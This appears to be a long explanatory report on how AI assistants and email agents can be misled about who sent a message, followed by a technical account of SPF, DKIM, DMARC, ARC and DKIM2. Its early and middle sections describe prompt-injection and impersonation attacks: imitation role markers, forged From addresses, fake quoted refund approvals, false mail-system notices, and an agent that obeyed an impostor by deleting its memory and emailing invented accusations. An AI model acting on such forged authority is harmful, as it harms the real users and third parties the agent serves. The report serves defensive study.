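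Both tests assume that an attacker can put any characters into a tool's output. Real software often alters some of them, for instance by replacing line breaks with codes. When Edelman and colleagues used AgentDojo's default data format, which does this, their attack still worked on GPT-5.4, with a ratio of 86.6%, but not on Claude Opus 5. When they switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped the quotation marks and line breaks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Formatting can evidently stop a particular attack on a particular model, but a developer would be unwise to depend on it.

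### Why fixing one weakness left the other

Companies train models on examples of attacks, and the table of rules suggests how this can go wrong. If every example has misleading wording and none has an imitation marker, a model can get them all right by following any marker it sees.

Edelman and colleagues observed this confusion about who said what in a very small model. After ordinary chat training, the model resisted fake speaker markers but not misleading wording. After further training on examples of misleading wording, it resisted those but began to fall for fake markers. It had shifted from relying on the wording to relying on the markers, without learning to tell real markers from fake ones.

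Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized model, gave a similar result. Before training, it answered every "Who Said What" question correctly in clean conversations and none correctly under attack. Training against misleading wording raised its accuracy on new attacks of that kind to 100%. Its accuracy rose only to 36.2% on a range of imitation markers and stayed at zero on imitations of Qwen's own markers. Training against imitation markers instead raised accuracy to 100% on new imitations but left it at zero on misleading wording.

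Training on both kinds would presumably help with both, and Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist everything they tried. But they worry that each round of training protects only against the tricks it includes. Other researchers have proposed changing the model's design, for example by adding a role signal to every token or processing each role's text in a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues note that these designs resist injections better, but that their inventors did not test them against imitation markers.

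### Catching the confusion from inside

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and check for role confusion while it runs. The software has a record of each message's actual role. If it could also determine which role the model has assigned, it could flag any mismatch.

The obvious way to detect an injected passage is to ask the model where the passage came from, but an attacker can evade this check by adding an instruction about how to answer such questions. Without that instruction, Qwen3.5-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B misidentified the source of every injected passage and of no clean one, so their wrong answers exposed the attack. With it, the check caught 25% of attacks on Qwen and almost none on Gemma. The check also requires extra computation.

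Ye and colleagues had left open whether probes could serve as detectors. Edelman and colleagues then built a detector from similar probes, mainly changing the training material from single messages of web text to whole conversations filled with random tokens. The detector scores every token in a tool's output and raises an alarm if any of them looks too much like a user's or the model's own text, so an attacker can't lower the score by surrounding the forgery with harmless padding.

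The new probes caught more than 99% of successful attacks without a false alarm, including the attacks that had defeated direct questioning. They did better than probes trained on real injections, even though their own training included none. These results are strong, but the clean test set had only 2,156 conversations, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 700. At that rate, a large mail service would get a great many false alarms. The researchers also tested the detector on only two models. A company that rents a model usually can't read its internal numbers, so the model's provider would have to run the probe.

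The detector catches only role spoofing. It misses injections that aren't disguised as coming from another role, as well as mistakes about which of two people said something.

### Two people under one label

The clerk's assistant made its mistake within a single role. The supplier's sentences and the manager's supposed reply both correctly carry the tool label, so a model that followed the real role markers perfectly could still report that the manager had approved the payment, and a perfect role detector would not catch the error.

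Moreover, no special token separates two correspondents, so the simple, reliable rule doesn't exist for them. The model has to rely on typed text, layout and writing style, all of which the supplier controls. Much the same cues misled models about users and tools, so it would be surprising if they were safe here. But neither Ye and colleagues nor Edelman and colleagues tested this, and their success rates don't apply to this case. A model might be better or worse at telling two people apart than at telling a user from a tool.

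Gibney's forged thread and the misattributed minerals quotation are closer to the clerk's case, but they involve different problems. In the minerals case, ChatGPT credited the wrong speaker even though the article it had named the right one. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and researchers could measure them by giving a model threads of known authorship and asking who wrote each sentence. In Gibney's thread, the text itself was false. If the supplier invented the manager's reply and copied the manager's style well, nothing in the email distinguishes it from a real one, and a more capable model has no more evidence than a weaker one. It can accurately tell the clerk only that the supplier's email contains a reply under her manager's name.

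## What goes wrong when an assistant acts on a forged sender or writes in someone's name?

A clerk who gets a supplier's email containing a reply under her manager's name can phone the manager to check, but an assistant with permission to queue payments might act on the reply before she sees it. Companies already let assistants change account details, answer billing questions and send mail for people who write in. These assistants can obey someone who merely claims to be the customer or the boss. They can also send a stranger's words from an address that readers have good reason to trust.

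### Taking the From address as proof

Customer-service agents take requests from people nobody at the company has met. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes tests that Inti De Ceukelaire presented at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and his research earned more than $50,000 in such rewards within a few weekends. Companies evidently thought some of the flaws were worth paying for. The write-up doesn't include how many agents resisted, so we can't tell from it how common the flaws are.

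Some agents accepted the visible From address as proof of identity. Anyone can type a customer's address there, and unless the company's mail system catches the forgery, the agent treats the writer as that customer. If the agent can share billing statements or transfer money, the forger can make it do so. The reply would normally go to the real customer, but some agents also sent it to other addresses listed in the forged email.

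If an agent has a memory, a forged email can change how it handles a later genuine one. In another of De Ceukelaire's scenarios, an agent that reads a company's support inbox receives a short note, apparently from an online service where the company has an account. The note contains instructions for handling the service's next message. That message is genuine and contains a login code, which the agent passes to the attacker. Checking the second email would reveal nothing wrong, because the false instruction was in the first.

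### One email, two addresses

Checking the sender doesn't help if the check and the agent look at different addresses. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an email with more than one From address. The security check examined and passed an address on a domain the attacker controlled. The agent then used another address, which belonged to the victim, to look up the account.

A related flaw needed only one address. Email addresses may contain extra text that mail servers ignore. The attacker wrote from his own address, with the victim's address in the ignored part. The company's account software read that part too and returned the victim's profile. In both cases, the software that checks the address should pass the verified result to the agent, so that nothing has to identify the customer again.

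De Ceukelaire also showed a forged approval much like the one in the clerk's email. Some support teams use a program that splits the quoted replies in an email into separate messages, each under its supposed writer's name. An attacker can type a false quoted reply from the support team into his own email, and the program will display it as a real message from the team. In De Ceukelaire's example, the false reply approved a $4,200 refund.

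The clerk's email at least showed the manager's words as a quotation inside the supplier's. Here the program removed that clue before the agent or a human supervisor saw the thread, so asking a person to confirm the refund might have helped little. But the company could have caught the forgery by checking its own record of what the support team sent.

### The Instagram takeovers

In the best-documented case with real victims, in spring 2026, attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to help them reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. They gave it their own email addresses, without forging any, and it sent the resets there. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that hackers had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

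The attack affected roughly 34,000 accounts, and hackers got into 20,000 of them, according to internal documents described in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026). More than 3,500 accounts also had their user names changed. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give a total of 20,225 people and a start date of 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered the problem on 31 May.

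Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the support tool "worked properly". Separate code should have compared the address the person supplied with the one on the account, but a bug prevented this. The letter calls its count of affected users an upper bound, because some may have been owners recovering their own accounts.

Meta's explanation makes sense, although the company has an interest in keeping blame away from its AI products. An assistant can't tell from a chat who is typing, so a sensible design leaves identity checks to ordinary software. If Meta is right, making the model more cautious would have been a poor substitute for the missing check. Security researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security that chatbots, like human support staff, are eager to help and can be tricked. His warning is fair in general, but these attackers seem to have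 needed to do little more than ask.

The attackers still couldn't log in to accounts with two-factor authentication, which doesn't depend on the assistant. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone.

Refusing all such requests would also hurt people who really are locked out of their accounts. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated agents had increased the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year. After the attacks, it paused one experiment and left its other AI support products running.

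### The owner's name in a new channel

An agent that works for one person should find it easier to recognise who is in charge. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that had email accounts, a lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, mostly through Discord, a chat service. Discord gives each user a permanent ID and a display name they can change.

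One researcher took the display name of Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, Ash checked the ID and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted the researcher as Chris. On the researcher's orders, it deleted the files holding its memory and instructions, changed its own name and reassigned administrative access.

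Discord's permanent ID could have exposed the impostor in the private channel too. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's ID into the agent's standing instructions, but note that this is harder for agents that work across several services. Chris's ID on Discord would not help Ash judge an email from someone calling himself Chris.

Two other agents did reject an impostor who emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that a thief had taken over Andy's Discord account. The agents suspected a trick, asked over Discord whether Andy still controlled the account, and took the reply as proof. They reached the right answer, but a thief in control of the account would also have said yes, and the agents would have believed him.

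These are single cases, and Shapira and colleagues say that several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The study shows that an agent can accept a display name as proof of identity, but not how often this happens.

### Forged messages from the mail system

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often attacks on email agents succeed, though its attacks imitate the mail system and not a person. The attack emails contained false technical notices, for example that the mailbox was full or that a message was stuck. Each notice suggested a plausible repair that did what the attacker wanted. An agent will usually refuse a blunt request to send private mail to a stranger, but it may comply if sending the mail looks necessary to finish the user's own task.

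In a controlled test with six models and four common toolkits for building agents, the attack succeeded in 353 of 480 attempts, or 73.5%. The rate ranged from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Four simpler kinds of injected command succeeded less than 9% of the time. When the researchers removed the false notice but kept the story about a repair, the success rate fell to 23.1%, so the apparent message from the mail system accounted for much of the attack's success.

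They then tried the attack on 63 working email applications from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software. Every application eventually sent private mail to the attacker, whichever of the six models the application used, after fewer than two attempts on average.

The "every one" result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers counted attempts until the first success. The total of 870 tests also appears to count 63 of them twice, since the tests with Gmail and GPT-5.2 are in both halves of the results. And we can learn little about the assistants built into Gmail or Outlook from applications on code-sharing sites. But 57 of the 63 applications could act without asking the user to confirm each step, so a real attacker would often have needed nobody's approval. Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to 67 developers, and 22 acknowledged the risk, but the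 flaws remained when the study came out.

Telling the models to distrust unsupported claims about the mailbox lowered the attacks' success rate only to 60.6%. Software that checked with the mail server whether the mailbox was full, then checked whether the proposed action suited the user's task, stopped all 480 attacks. The researchers designed this defence against their own attack, so the perfect score is not very surprising, but checking with the supposed source applies more widely, and for the clerk it would mean asking her manager.

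### Confused deputies

The attackers in these cases used permissions that weren't their own. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone tricks it into using its authority for another person. The name comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that also held the company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write some of its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

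AI agents can make the same mistake when they take requests in plain language. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* describes a month of tests on two agents in use at a company, one for IT and security questions and the other for software developers. The agents carried out requests using their own accounts' broad rights instead of the rights of the person asking. In conversations with several participants, one also leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. The summary gives no success rates. At the clerk's company, if the agent has the right to approve payments and the clerk doesn't, she could get one approved by asking the agent.

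Being able to send mail from a trusted address is also a kind of authority. De Ceukelaire found a support chatbot that could email people a transcript of their conversation and continue it by email. He forged a customer's address, added a simple prompt, and the chatbot sent the customer a phishing email from the company's real support address. The message could pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and those results would be correct because the company's own system had sent it, but an attacker had written the dangerous part. Checking the sender's address before clicking would not have exposed the attack.

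Beede got a similar result inside a company, where an agent posted a phishing message to an all-staff Slack channel. Colleagues would have seen it under the name of a tool they used at work.

Even a simple out-of-office autoresponder can be a confused deputy. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire explain how an attacker can email a customer who is on holiday, falsely claiming to be a company and putting an instruction in the subject line. Out-of-office replies often repeat the subject line of the message they answer, so the customer's mail server can send the instruction to the company's support agent in a genuine, signed email that the customer didn't write. A mail server that rejected the original forged message would prevent this.

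An impostor can also use an assistant to spread false accusations to other people. After the main study, one of the researchers in *Agents of Chaos* again posed as Ash's owner and reported an emergency, with invented accusations against a named man. Ash emailed the accusations to its whole mailing list, and within minutes people were asking about them. In a separate test, an agent had refused to forge a sender's address, calling this unethical, but Ash could spread the accusations without forging anything because it used its own account.

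Software that reads mail may also trust a consistent address too much. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, told email agents to look for phishing by comparing the sender's domain with the domain in the email's link. With the best of these instructions, agents caught 93.7% of phishing emails in a synthetic test set and wrongly flagged 3.8% of legitimate ones. When the attacker registered one domain and used it for both, agents given such instructions lost up to half of their ability to detect phishing. The agents had followed their instructions, but matching domains show only that the same party may control both. An attacker who gets a company's own agent to send the email has a further advantage, because the domain carries the company's reputation.

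### From the manager, sent by someone else

Most people who send mail for others have permission. Email's standard message format, RFC 5322, therefore has separate fields for the author and the sender. In its example, a secretary sends a message for someone else, whose address goes in the From field, and the secretary's address goes in the Sender field. When the author and the sender are the same, the standard recommends leaving out the Sender field. Some mail programs show both names, for example as "the secretary on behalf of the manager".

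If the clerk reads a draft from "Help me write", agrees with it and presses send, she is both author and sender, so a Sender field would be redundant. The field was never meant to record who helped with the wording, whether a colleague or a program.

An agent that sends replies on its own is much more like the secretary. The Sender field could name the agent, or the company that runs it, while the From field named the user. There is little sign that assistants do this. Wu and colleagues describe email agents that fill in fields such as the subject, recipient, From address and text, but don't mention Sender. In their phishing test, they counted an attack as successful when a contact received the message from the victim's own account. This is weak evidence about commercial assistants, and there seems to be no published survey of how many use the Sender field or add a visible notice instead.

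An agent working inside a user's mailbox may have no address of its own to put in the field. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested did have their own accounts, so a recipient could see that the mail came from Ash and not from Chris. A separate account is a clearer form of disclosure than a field many readers never see, but the recipient still couldn't tell that the order had come from somebody pretending to be Chris.

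The Sender field also proves nothing by itself, because whoever prepares the message can falsify it. In De Ceukelaire's test with more than one From address, the agent sent the victim's data to the attacker's address in the Sender field. A company that uses the field to disclose that an assistant sent a message should therefore not let its assistants rely on the field in incoming mail.

Suppose the clerk's agent emails the supplier, without her involvement, that her manager has approved the payment. Even an honest entry in the Sender field could show only that a program sent the email, not whether the clerk had read it or whether anyone had asked the manager.

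## How does email check a sender, and what does a pass prove?

For most of email's history, anyone could falsify the From field as easily as the Sender field. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008) describes the protocol that mail servers use to pass messages to each other, and warns that even "fairly casual users" can connect to a server and make a message seem to come from somewhere else. A revision of that specification was still waiting for publication in spring 2026, according to *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)* from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

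The protocol separates a message's envelope from its content. The sending server first sends the envelope, which is the hidden MailFrom address followed by the recipients' addresses. It then sends the content, which includes the From line, the subject and the text. Klensin points out that the addresses on the envelope have no inherent relationship to those in the content. A stranger could therefore put their own address on the envelope and the supplier's in the From line.

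This freedom was partly deliberate. Klensin calls attempts to stop people from using other addresses "largely misguided", because they also obstruct legitimate mail, such as a message one person sends on another's behalf. He thought real security required digital signatures on the messages themselves. S/MIME, one system for signing messages, can verify individual people, but they need keys and a way to find each other's keys. It is common in some sectors, such as government, but not on the internet at large (Herr and Levine, 2026, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*). The checks that did spread, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, verify only domains.

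### SPF: a list of permitted servers

An SPF record lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. The domain's owner publishes it in the Domain Name System (DNS), a public directory of information about domains. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, explains that SPF is needed because existing protocols let a sending server use any MailFrom address.

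Suppose the supplier owns supplier.example, uses mail.supplier.example for its return addresses, and sends all its mail from one server, whose network address is 192.0.2.10. It could publish this record for mail.supplier.example:

`v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.10 -all`

The record authorises only that server. When a server tries to deliver a message to the clerk's company, the company's mail server looks up the SPF record for the domain in the MailFrom address and checks whether the record covers the connecting server's network address.

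SPF checks the MailFrom address, which the clerk doesn't see. An attacker can put their own domain there, publish an SPF record for their own server and get a genuine pass, whatever the From line contains. Many records are also too permissive. Herr and Levine explain that receivers' historically lax enforcement of SPF led many owners to authorise very large ranges of network addresses. The engineers who revised DMARC discussed dropping SPF from it but couldn't agree.

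### DKIM: a signature from a domain

With DKIM, the sending server signs the message. The domain's owner creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other in the DNS. The server uses the secret key to compute a signature from the message's text and some of its header fields, including From. It then adds the signature to the header, with a *d* tag that names the signing domain and an *s* tag that identifies which of the domain's keys to use.

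The receiving server reads the tags, fetches the public key and tests the signature against the message as it arrived. A valid signature shows that the signer had the secret key and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

The domain that signs a message with DKIM can differ from the one in the From line. An attacker who owns attacker.example can sign a message that claims to come from supplier.example, and the signature will be valid for attacker.example. Herr and Levine describe DKIM as letting a domain's owner claim "some responsibility" for a message, which criminals can do for their own mail.

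### DMARC: a comparison with the visible address

A message passes DMARC only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one the reader sees in the From field. Engineers call this match alignment. In strict mode, the two domains must be identical. In relaxed mode, which nearly all domain owners find sufficient, they need only belong to the same organisation's domain, as mail.supplier.example and supplier.example do.

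To use DMARC, a domain's owner publishes a record in the DNS, under the domain's name with `_dmarc` in front. The table shows the checks on the supplier's email to the clerk and on a forgery with the same From address. The supplier's values are modelled on a sample in Herr and Levine.

| Step | Supplier's email | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Visible From address | accounts@supplier.example | accounts@supplier.example |
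| Hidden MailFrom address | returns@mail.supplier.example | x9@attacker.example |
| Connecting server | 192.0.2.10 | 203.0.113.66 |
| SPF result | Pass for mail.supplier.example | Pass for attacker.example |
| DKIM result | Valid, *d* = supplier.example | Valid, *d* = attacker.example |
| DMARC record at `_dmarc.supplier.example` | `v=DMARC1; p=reject` | `v=DMARC1; p=reject` |
| SPF domain matches From? | Yes, in relaxed mode | No |
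| DKIM domain matches From? | Yes, identical | No |
| DMARC result | Pass | Fail |

The forgery passes SPF and has a valid DKIM signature, but both results are for attacker.example, so it fails DMARC. The supplier's email has two matching results and needs only one, so it would still pass DMARC if SPF failed, which often happens when someone forwards a message.

Relaxed mode is risky if an owner lets others run part of its domain. Suppose the supplier hires a marketing agency and gives it control of news.supplier.example. The agency could publish an SPF record for that subdomain, then send mail from accounts@supplier.example that would pass. Strict mode would prevent this.

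DMARC can also return neither a pass nor a fail. If the supplier's domain has no DMARC record and no parent domain's record applies, the result is "none". If the DNS lookup goes wrong, the result is an error. An assistant that treated every message without a pass as a forgery would therefore accuse many honest senders, including some whose authorised mail fails DMARC.

### What the owner requests and what the receiver does

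The *p* in the supplier's record is its policy, a request to receivers about how to handle messages that fail. "None" means the supplier expresses no preference. "Quarantine" means the supplier considers such messages suspicious, and a receiver that honours the policy will keep them out of the inbox. "Reject" means the supplier considers any failure a clear sign that the domain was used without permission.

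Owners usually start with "none" and ask receivers for regular reports on mail that uses their domain. A company may have overlooked a server, or not know that one of its departments has hired a mailing firm. According to Herr and Levine, an owner can need many months of reports to be sure that all its mail passes.

The receiver makes the final decision, but the current rules forbid it to refuse a message solely because it failed and the policy is "reject". Without other evidence, the receiver must treat the message as if the policy were "quarantine". This is meant to protect honest mail that fails, for instance because a mailing list altered it. But Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make allowances for such mail, and they doubt their advice will change this.

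So whether the forgery in the table reaches the clerk depends a good deal on the supplier's policy. It probably won't if the policy is "reject", but it may well appear in her inbox if the policy is "none". The rules recommend that her mail server record the failure in a header field, but she won't normally see that field, and neither will an assistant that receives only the visible text.

### What changed in May 2026

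These rules come from RFC 9989, which Herr and Levine edited. RFCs are numbered documents that contain the IETF's standards and other material. An industry group drafted the previous version of DMARC, RFC 7489, outside the IETF, and it was published in 2015 as an informational document. The RFC Editor (2026) announced the new version as a Proposed Standard, which puts DMARC on the IETF's standards track for the first time. The basic test is still alignment with the From domain.

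The largest technical change is in how a receiver finds a domain's policy and decides which domains belong together. Receivers used to consult a Public Suffix List, which contains endings such as .com and .co.uk under which separate organisations register names. The old document didn't require a particular list or say how often to update it, so two receivers could reach different conclusions about the same email.

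RFC 9989 replaces the list with a "DNS Tree Walk". Suppose the supplier sends a message from invoices.eu.supplier.example. The receiver looks for a record at these names:

1. `_dmarc.invoices.eu.supplier.example`
2. `_dmarc.eu.supplier.example`
3. `_dmarc.supplier.example`
4. `_dmarc.example`

If only supplier.example has a record, its policy applies. To test relaxed alignment, the receiver makes a similar search for each domain involved. In each search, it normally takes the shortest name that has a record as the organisation's domain, then checks whether both searches gave the same domain. A search stops after eight queries so that an attacker can't tie up a mail server with a domain name made of hundreds of parts.

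The new version also adds three tags to the record. The *np* tag sets a policy for subdomains that don't exist, which would cover mail from a forger who invents refunds.supplier.example. The *psd* tag indicates whether a domain is a public suffix like .com, which helps the search stop in the right place. The *t* tag lets an owner test a policy by asking receivers to apply the next milder one, such as "quarantine" instead of "reject".

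The *t* tag partly replaces *pct*, which let domain owners ask receivers to apply a policy to only a percentage of failing messages. Receivers usually applied the percentage incorrectly unless it was 0 or 100. RFC 9989 also removes *rf* and *ri*, which covered the format and frequency of reports.

Receivers that still use the old method may get a different result for the same message than those that have switched. Herr and Levine note that a domain owner can avoid this by using strict alignment and publishing a record for every domain in its From addresses, but nearly all owners use relaxed alignment.

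### What a pass leaves open

According to Herr and Levine, a DMARC pass indicates only that the owner of the From domain authorised its use for that message. The receiver has actually established slightly less, which is that the message came from a server on the owner's list or has a signature made with the owner's key. If the list includes a mailing company's servers, and that company is careless about which customers may use which domains, a stranger's message could pass without the owner intending it. The checks also rely on the DNS, so someone who can forge its answers can change the result.

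SPF, DKIM and DMARC don't verify the part of the address before the @ sign. If a supplier's employee got the company's server to send a message from director@supplier.example, it would pass just as the accounts department's mail does. The supplier's own controls determine whether the server allows this, and the clerk can't inspect them. With a Gmail address, a pass shows that Google authorised the message, and the clerk has to rely on Google to stop its users from writing under each other's addresses.

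If a thief logs in to the supplier's real account and sends a message, it will also pass, because it leaves through the same server and gets the same signature as any other message from that account. The checks also can't tell whether a person or an AI agent wrote the text.

DMARC does not check the Sender field, where an honest company could disclose that an agent sent the message. The designers considered checking it but decided against it because mail programs don't treat the field consistently, and a forger could have put a domain that passes in Sender while the reader saw a different one in From.

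The checks still make it much harder to forge the supplier's exact domain, and they let a mail service judge a domain by its past behaviour without blaming it for other people's forgeries. But a pass does not show that a message is honest or safe, and receivers may quarantine or refuse mail that passes.

### Misleading names that pass

DMARC directly targets only the forgery of an exact domain. An attacker can get around it by registering a similar domain. Because the attacker owns that domain, they can publish the right records for it, sign their mail and pass.

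*Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (Veit, Mossano and colleagues, 2026) describes thirteen ways to mislead readers about a sender. DMARC was designed to stop only one of them, writing somebody else's exact address in the From field. The table adapts some of the others to the clerk, whose company uses the domain buyer.example.

| From field | What the clerk may think she sees | Domain the attacker owns |
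|---|---|---|
| `"Your manager" <x9@attacker.example>` | Her manager's name | attacker.example |
| `"manager@buyer.example" <x9@attacker.example>` | Her manager's address | attacker.example |
| `accounts@supplier.example.attacker.example` | The supplier's domain | attacker.example |
| `accounts@supplier-billing.example` | A department of the supplier | supplier-billing.example |
| `accounts@suppiler.example` | The supplier's domain | suppiler.example |

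The first two rows use the display name, which DMARC doesn't check. Some mail programs show this name and hide the real address, so the clerk could see only manager@buyer.example. Others show the real address when the display name contains what looks like an address. Veit and colleagues found that an attacker may be able to get around this by replacing the @ with a nearly identical character.

Attackers can also replace letters in a domain with lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic "е" for the Latin one, or make a subdomain so long that the rest of the address runs off the screen. The catalogue explains how these tricks work but doesn't measure how many people fall for them.

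An assistant could help here, because software can distinguish characters that look identical to a person. But it makes things worse if it relies on the display name and begins its summary with "Your manager asks you to pay". The summary then identifies the sender by an unchecked name and omits the domain, which is the only part of the From field that DMARC checked.

Some deceptive messages do come from the domain they appear to come from. Many file-sharing services let users add a note when they share a document. An attacker can put a phishing link in that note, and the service will send it from its own address. As with the support chatbot that De Ceukelaire got to email a customer, the message can pass even though an attacker wrote the dangerous part.

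Veit and colleagues also describe a variant of Weddige's forwarding trick, in which the email loads its styling from the attacker's server. The attacker can change what the clerk sees after her manager has forwarded the email. This can work even if the manager signs the email with S/MIME, because the signature doesn't cover the styling file.

Programs may also differ in which address they use as the From address. DMARC is designed for messages with exactly one From domain, and Herr and Levine warn that an attacker can include several so that the message escapes the check while the mail program displays the forged address. De Ceukelaire's email with more than one From address exploited a similar difference. Since most messages with several From domains are abusive or unwanted, a receiver may refuse them. Otherwise it can check each domain and apply the strictest policy among those that fail,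 though it needs to limit how many it checks.

### The quoted approval

The clerk's email, in the middle column of the first table, correctly passes DMARC because the supplier sent it from its own server and signed it with its own key. The supposed reply from her manager is in the body of the message, which DMARC does not check.

A DKIM signature covers the body of the email, including the quotation, but it shows only that the words haven't changed since the supplier's server signed them. If someone at the supplier invented the approval before sending the email, it would still pass DKIM.

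A genuine approval would look the same. If the manager did write the reply, her company's server may have signed the original email. But when the supplier's employee quoted it, the mail program copied her words without the signature, so the clerk's server cannot check whether the quotation is real.

A stricter policy at the clerk's own company wouldn't help. Suppose buyer.example has a "reject" policy. If the supplier sent a separate email with manager@buyer.example in the From field, it would fail DMARC, and the company's server would probably refuse it. But the supplier can instead type that address above a few lines of text in its own email. The policy covers only mail with buyer.example in the From field, and this email has supplier.example there.

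If the approval turns out to be false, the DKIM signature may help the company prove that the approval was already in the email when it left the supplier's server. That could help in a dispute over the €18,000, but it won't stop the clerk from paying.

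## What happens to the proof when an intermediary changes the message?

An assistant that summarises an email replaces all the text that the sender's server signed, so the DKIM signature can't authenticate the summary. A milder form of this problem first arose with mailing lists, because many add a line or two to every message they pass on.

Suppose the clerk's manager did write about the invoice, to a mailing list that her company and the supplier share for a joint project. Her message has four lines:

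1. I have seen the invoice for €18,000.
2. I approve the payment.
3. Please wait until the missing parts arrive.
4. I am back on Monday.

Her company's server signs the message and sends it to project@lists.example. The list's server adds a fifth line, "Sent through the project list", and sends copies to the subscribers, including the supplier's accounts department.

### How forwarding breaks SPF and a footer breaks DKIM

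The copy reaches the supplier from the list's server, which buyer.example hasn't authorised. If the list kept the manager's MailFrom address, SPF fails. If the list substituted its own return address, SPF passes for lists.example, which doesn't match the manager's address in the From field. Her company can't solve this by authorising the list's server, because other recipients forward mail through servers it doesn't know about. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) calls it "operationally infeasible" for senders to cover every possible forwarder.

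The DKIM signature would still be valid if the message had only been forwarded, but adding the footer breaks it. The signature covers a hash of the message body, a short value computed from the text that changes if even one character is altered. The supplier's server hashes the five lines it received, gets a different value from the one the manager's company signed, and rejects the signature. With no valid result for buyer.example, the message fails DMARC, and the supplier's server may quarantine or refuse it even though the manager wrote it.

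A common workaround is for the list to replace the manager's address in the From field with its own. The message then passes DMARC for lists.example, but the supplier no longer sees the manager's address, even though it was correct and DMARC is meant to protect the From field.

### ARC: a signed record of earlier checks

The Authenticated Received Chain, or ARC, was an attempt to carry the original result past the intermediary. The IETF published it as an experiment in 2019. An intermediary that takes part checks each message on arrival and adds three header fields before sending it on:

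- ARC-Authentication-Results records what the checks found. In the example, the list's server would note that SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed for buyer.example.
- ARC-Message-Signature is the list's own signature on the message as it leaves, including the footer.
- ARC-Seal is a signature on the ARC fields themselves. It also notes whether any earlier links in the chain were valid. The list is the first link, so it has none to report.

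A second forwarder would add another set of three, numbered 2. When the supplier's server finds that the message fails DMARC, it can check the chain and learn that, according to lists.example, the message passed before the footer was added.

The supplier's server still has only the list's record as evidence of this. A dishonest list could write the four lines itself, put the manager's address in the From field and record a pass that never happened, and the chain would still be valid. The chain also wouldn't show what the list had changed, or whether the message had gone through other intermediaries that don't use ARC.

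### The case for retiring ARC

In April 2026 Adams and Levine proposed that the IETF end the ARC experiment and reclassify the protocol as "Historic". Their main reason is that a valid signature doesn't make the signer trustworthy. A receiver that wants to accept a message despite a DMARC failure has to know which intermediaries report honestly, and that requires a reputation system covering potentially thousands of them. Adams and Levine note that ten years of attempts to build one for the whole internet failed, and they know of no plan to try again.

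Receivers that used ARC resorted to lists of approved intermediaries whose reports they accepted. This worked between organisations that knew each other, but forwarders are too numerous and change too often for anyone to list them all. The lists also gave attackers a reason to send mail through careless approved intermediaries. ARC worked well inside single organisations, but they needed it least because the operator already trusted its own servers.

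The missing record of changes made the trust problem worse. A receiver couldn't tell whether a list had added a footer or rewritten the payment instructions, so its decision depended entirely on how much it trusted the list.

Not everyone in the working group agreed. When the idea came up in January, Seth Blank (2026), one of the group's two chairs, replied on its mailing list in a personal capacity that Google and Microsoft used ARC and found it valuable. Both companies' help pages tell people who modify messages to add ARC fields. Blank wanted usage data before any decision and thought ARC should be retired by a successor. Both sides may be right, since a list of approved intermediaries can help many people when a mailbox provider like Google uses it, even though the method would never work for every receiver.

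The proposal has since stalled. Suped's *ARC is being retired* (2026), a regularly updated article by a company that sells DMARC monitoring, reports that a revised draft appeared on 21 October. On 14 November Barry Leiba, the other chair, suggested marking the draft "dead" and returning to the question once DKIM2 is finished. He left comments open until the end of the month. As of 22 November, ARC was still an experimental standard, and Suped advised companies to keep running ARC systems that already work.

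### DKIM2: a change that the receiver can undo

Three engineers from Yahoo, Google and Fastmail are drafting DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM, at the IETF. One of them, Richard Clayton, told the DMARC mailing list that DKIM2 should make ARC unnecessary and leave few cases where a receiver has to trust an intermediary.

The version of 1 November 2026, by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, uses the term "reviser" for a forwarder whose changes break the existing signatures. A reviser has to attach a "recipe", a set of instructions for turning the new text back into the old. For the footer, the recipe is short:

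`{"b": [{"c": [1, 4]}]}`

Here *b* stands for the body and *c* for copy. The receiver copies lines 1 to 4 and leaves out the rest. If the list had also reworded line 3, the recipe would have to supply the old wording in a *d* step, for data:

`{"b": [{"c": [1, 2]}, {"d": ["Please wait until the missing parts arrive."]}, {"c": [4, 4]}]}`

Each organisation that signs the message also records the envelope addresses it used. With only the footer added, the supplier receives these two records:

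| | From the manager's company | From the mailing list |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | Lines 1 to 4 | Lines 1 to 4 and the footer |
| Body hash | Of four lines | Of five lines |
| Recipe | None | Copy lines 1 to 4 |
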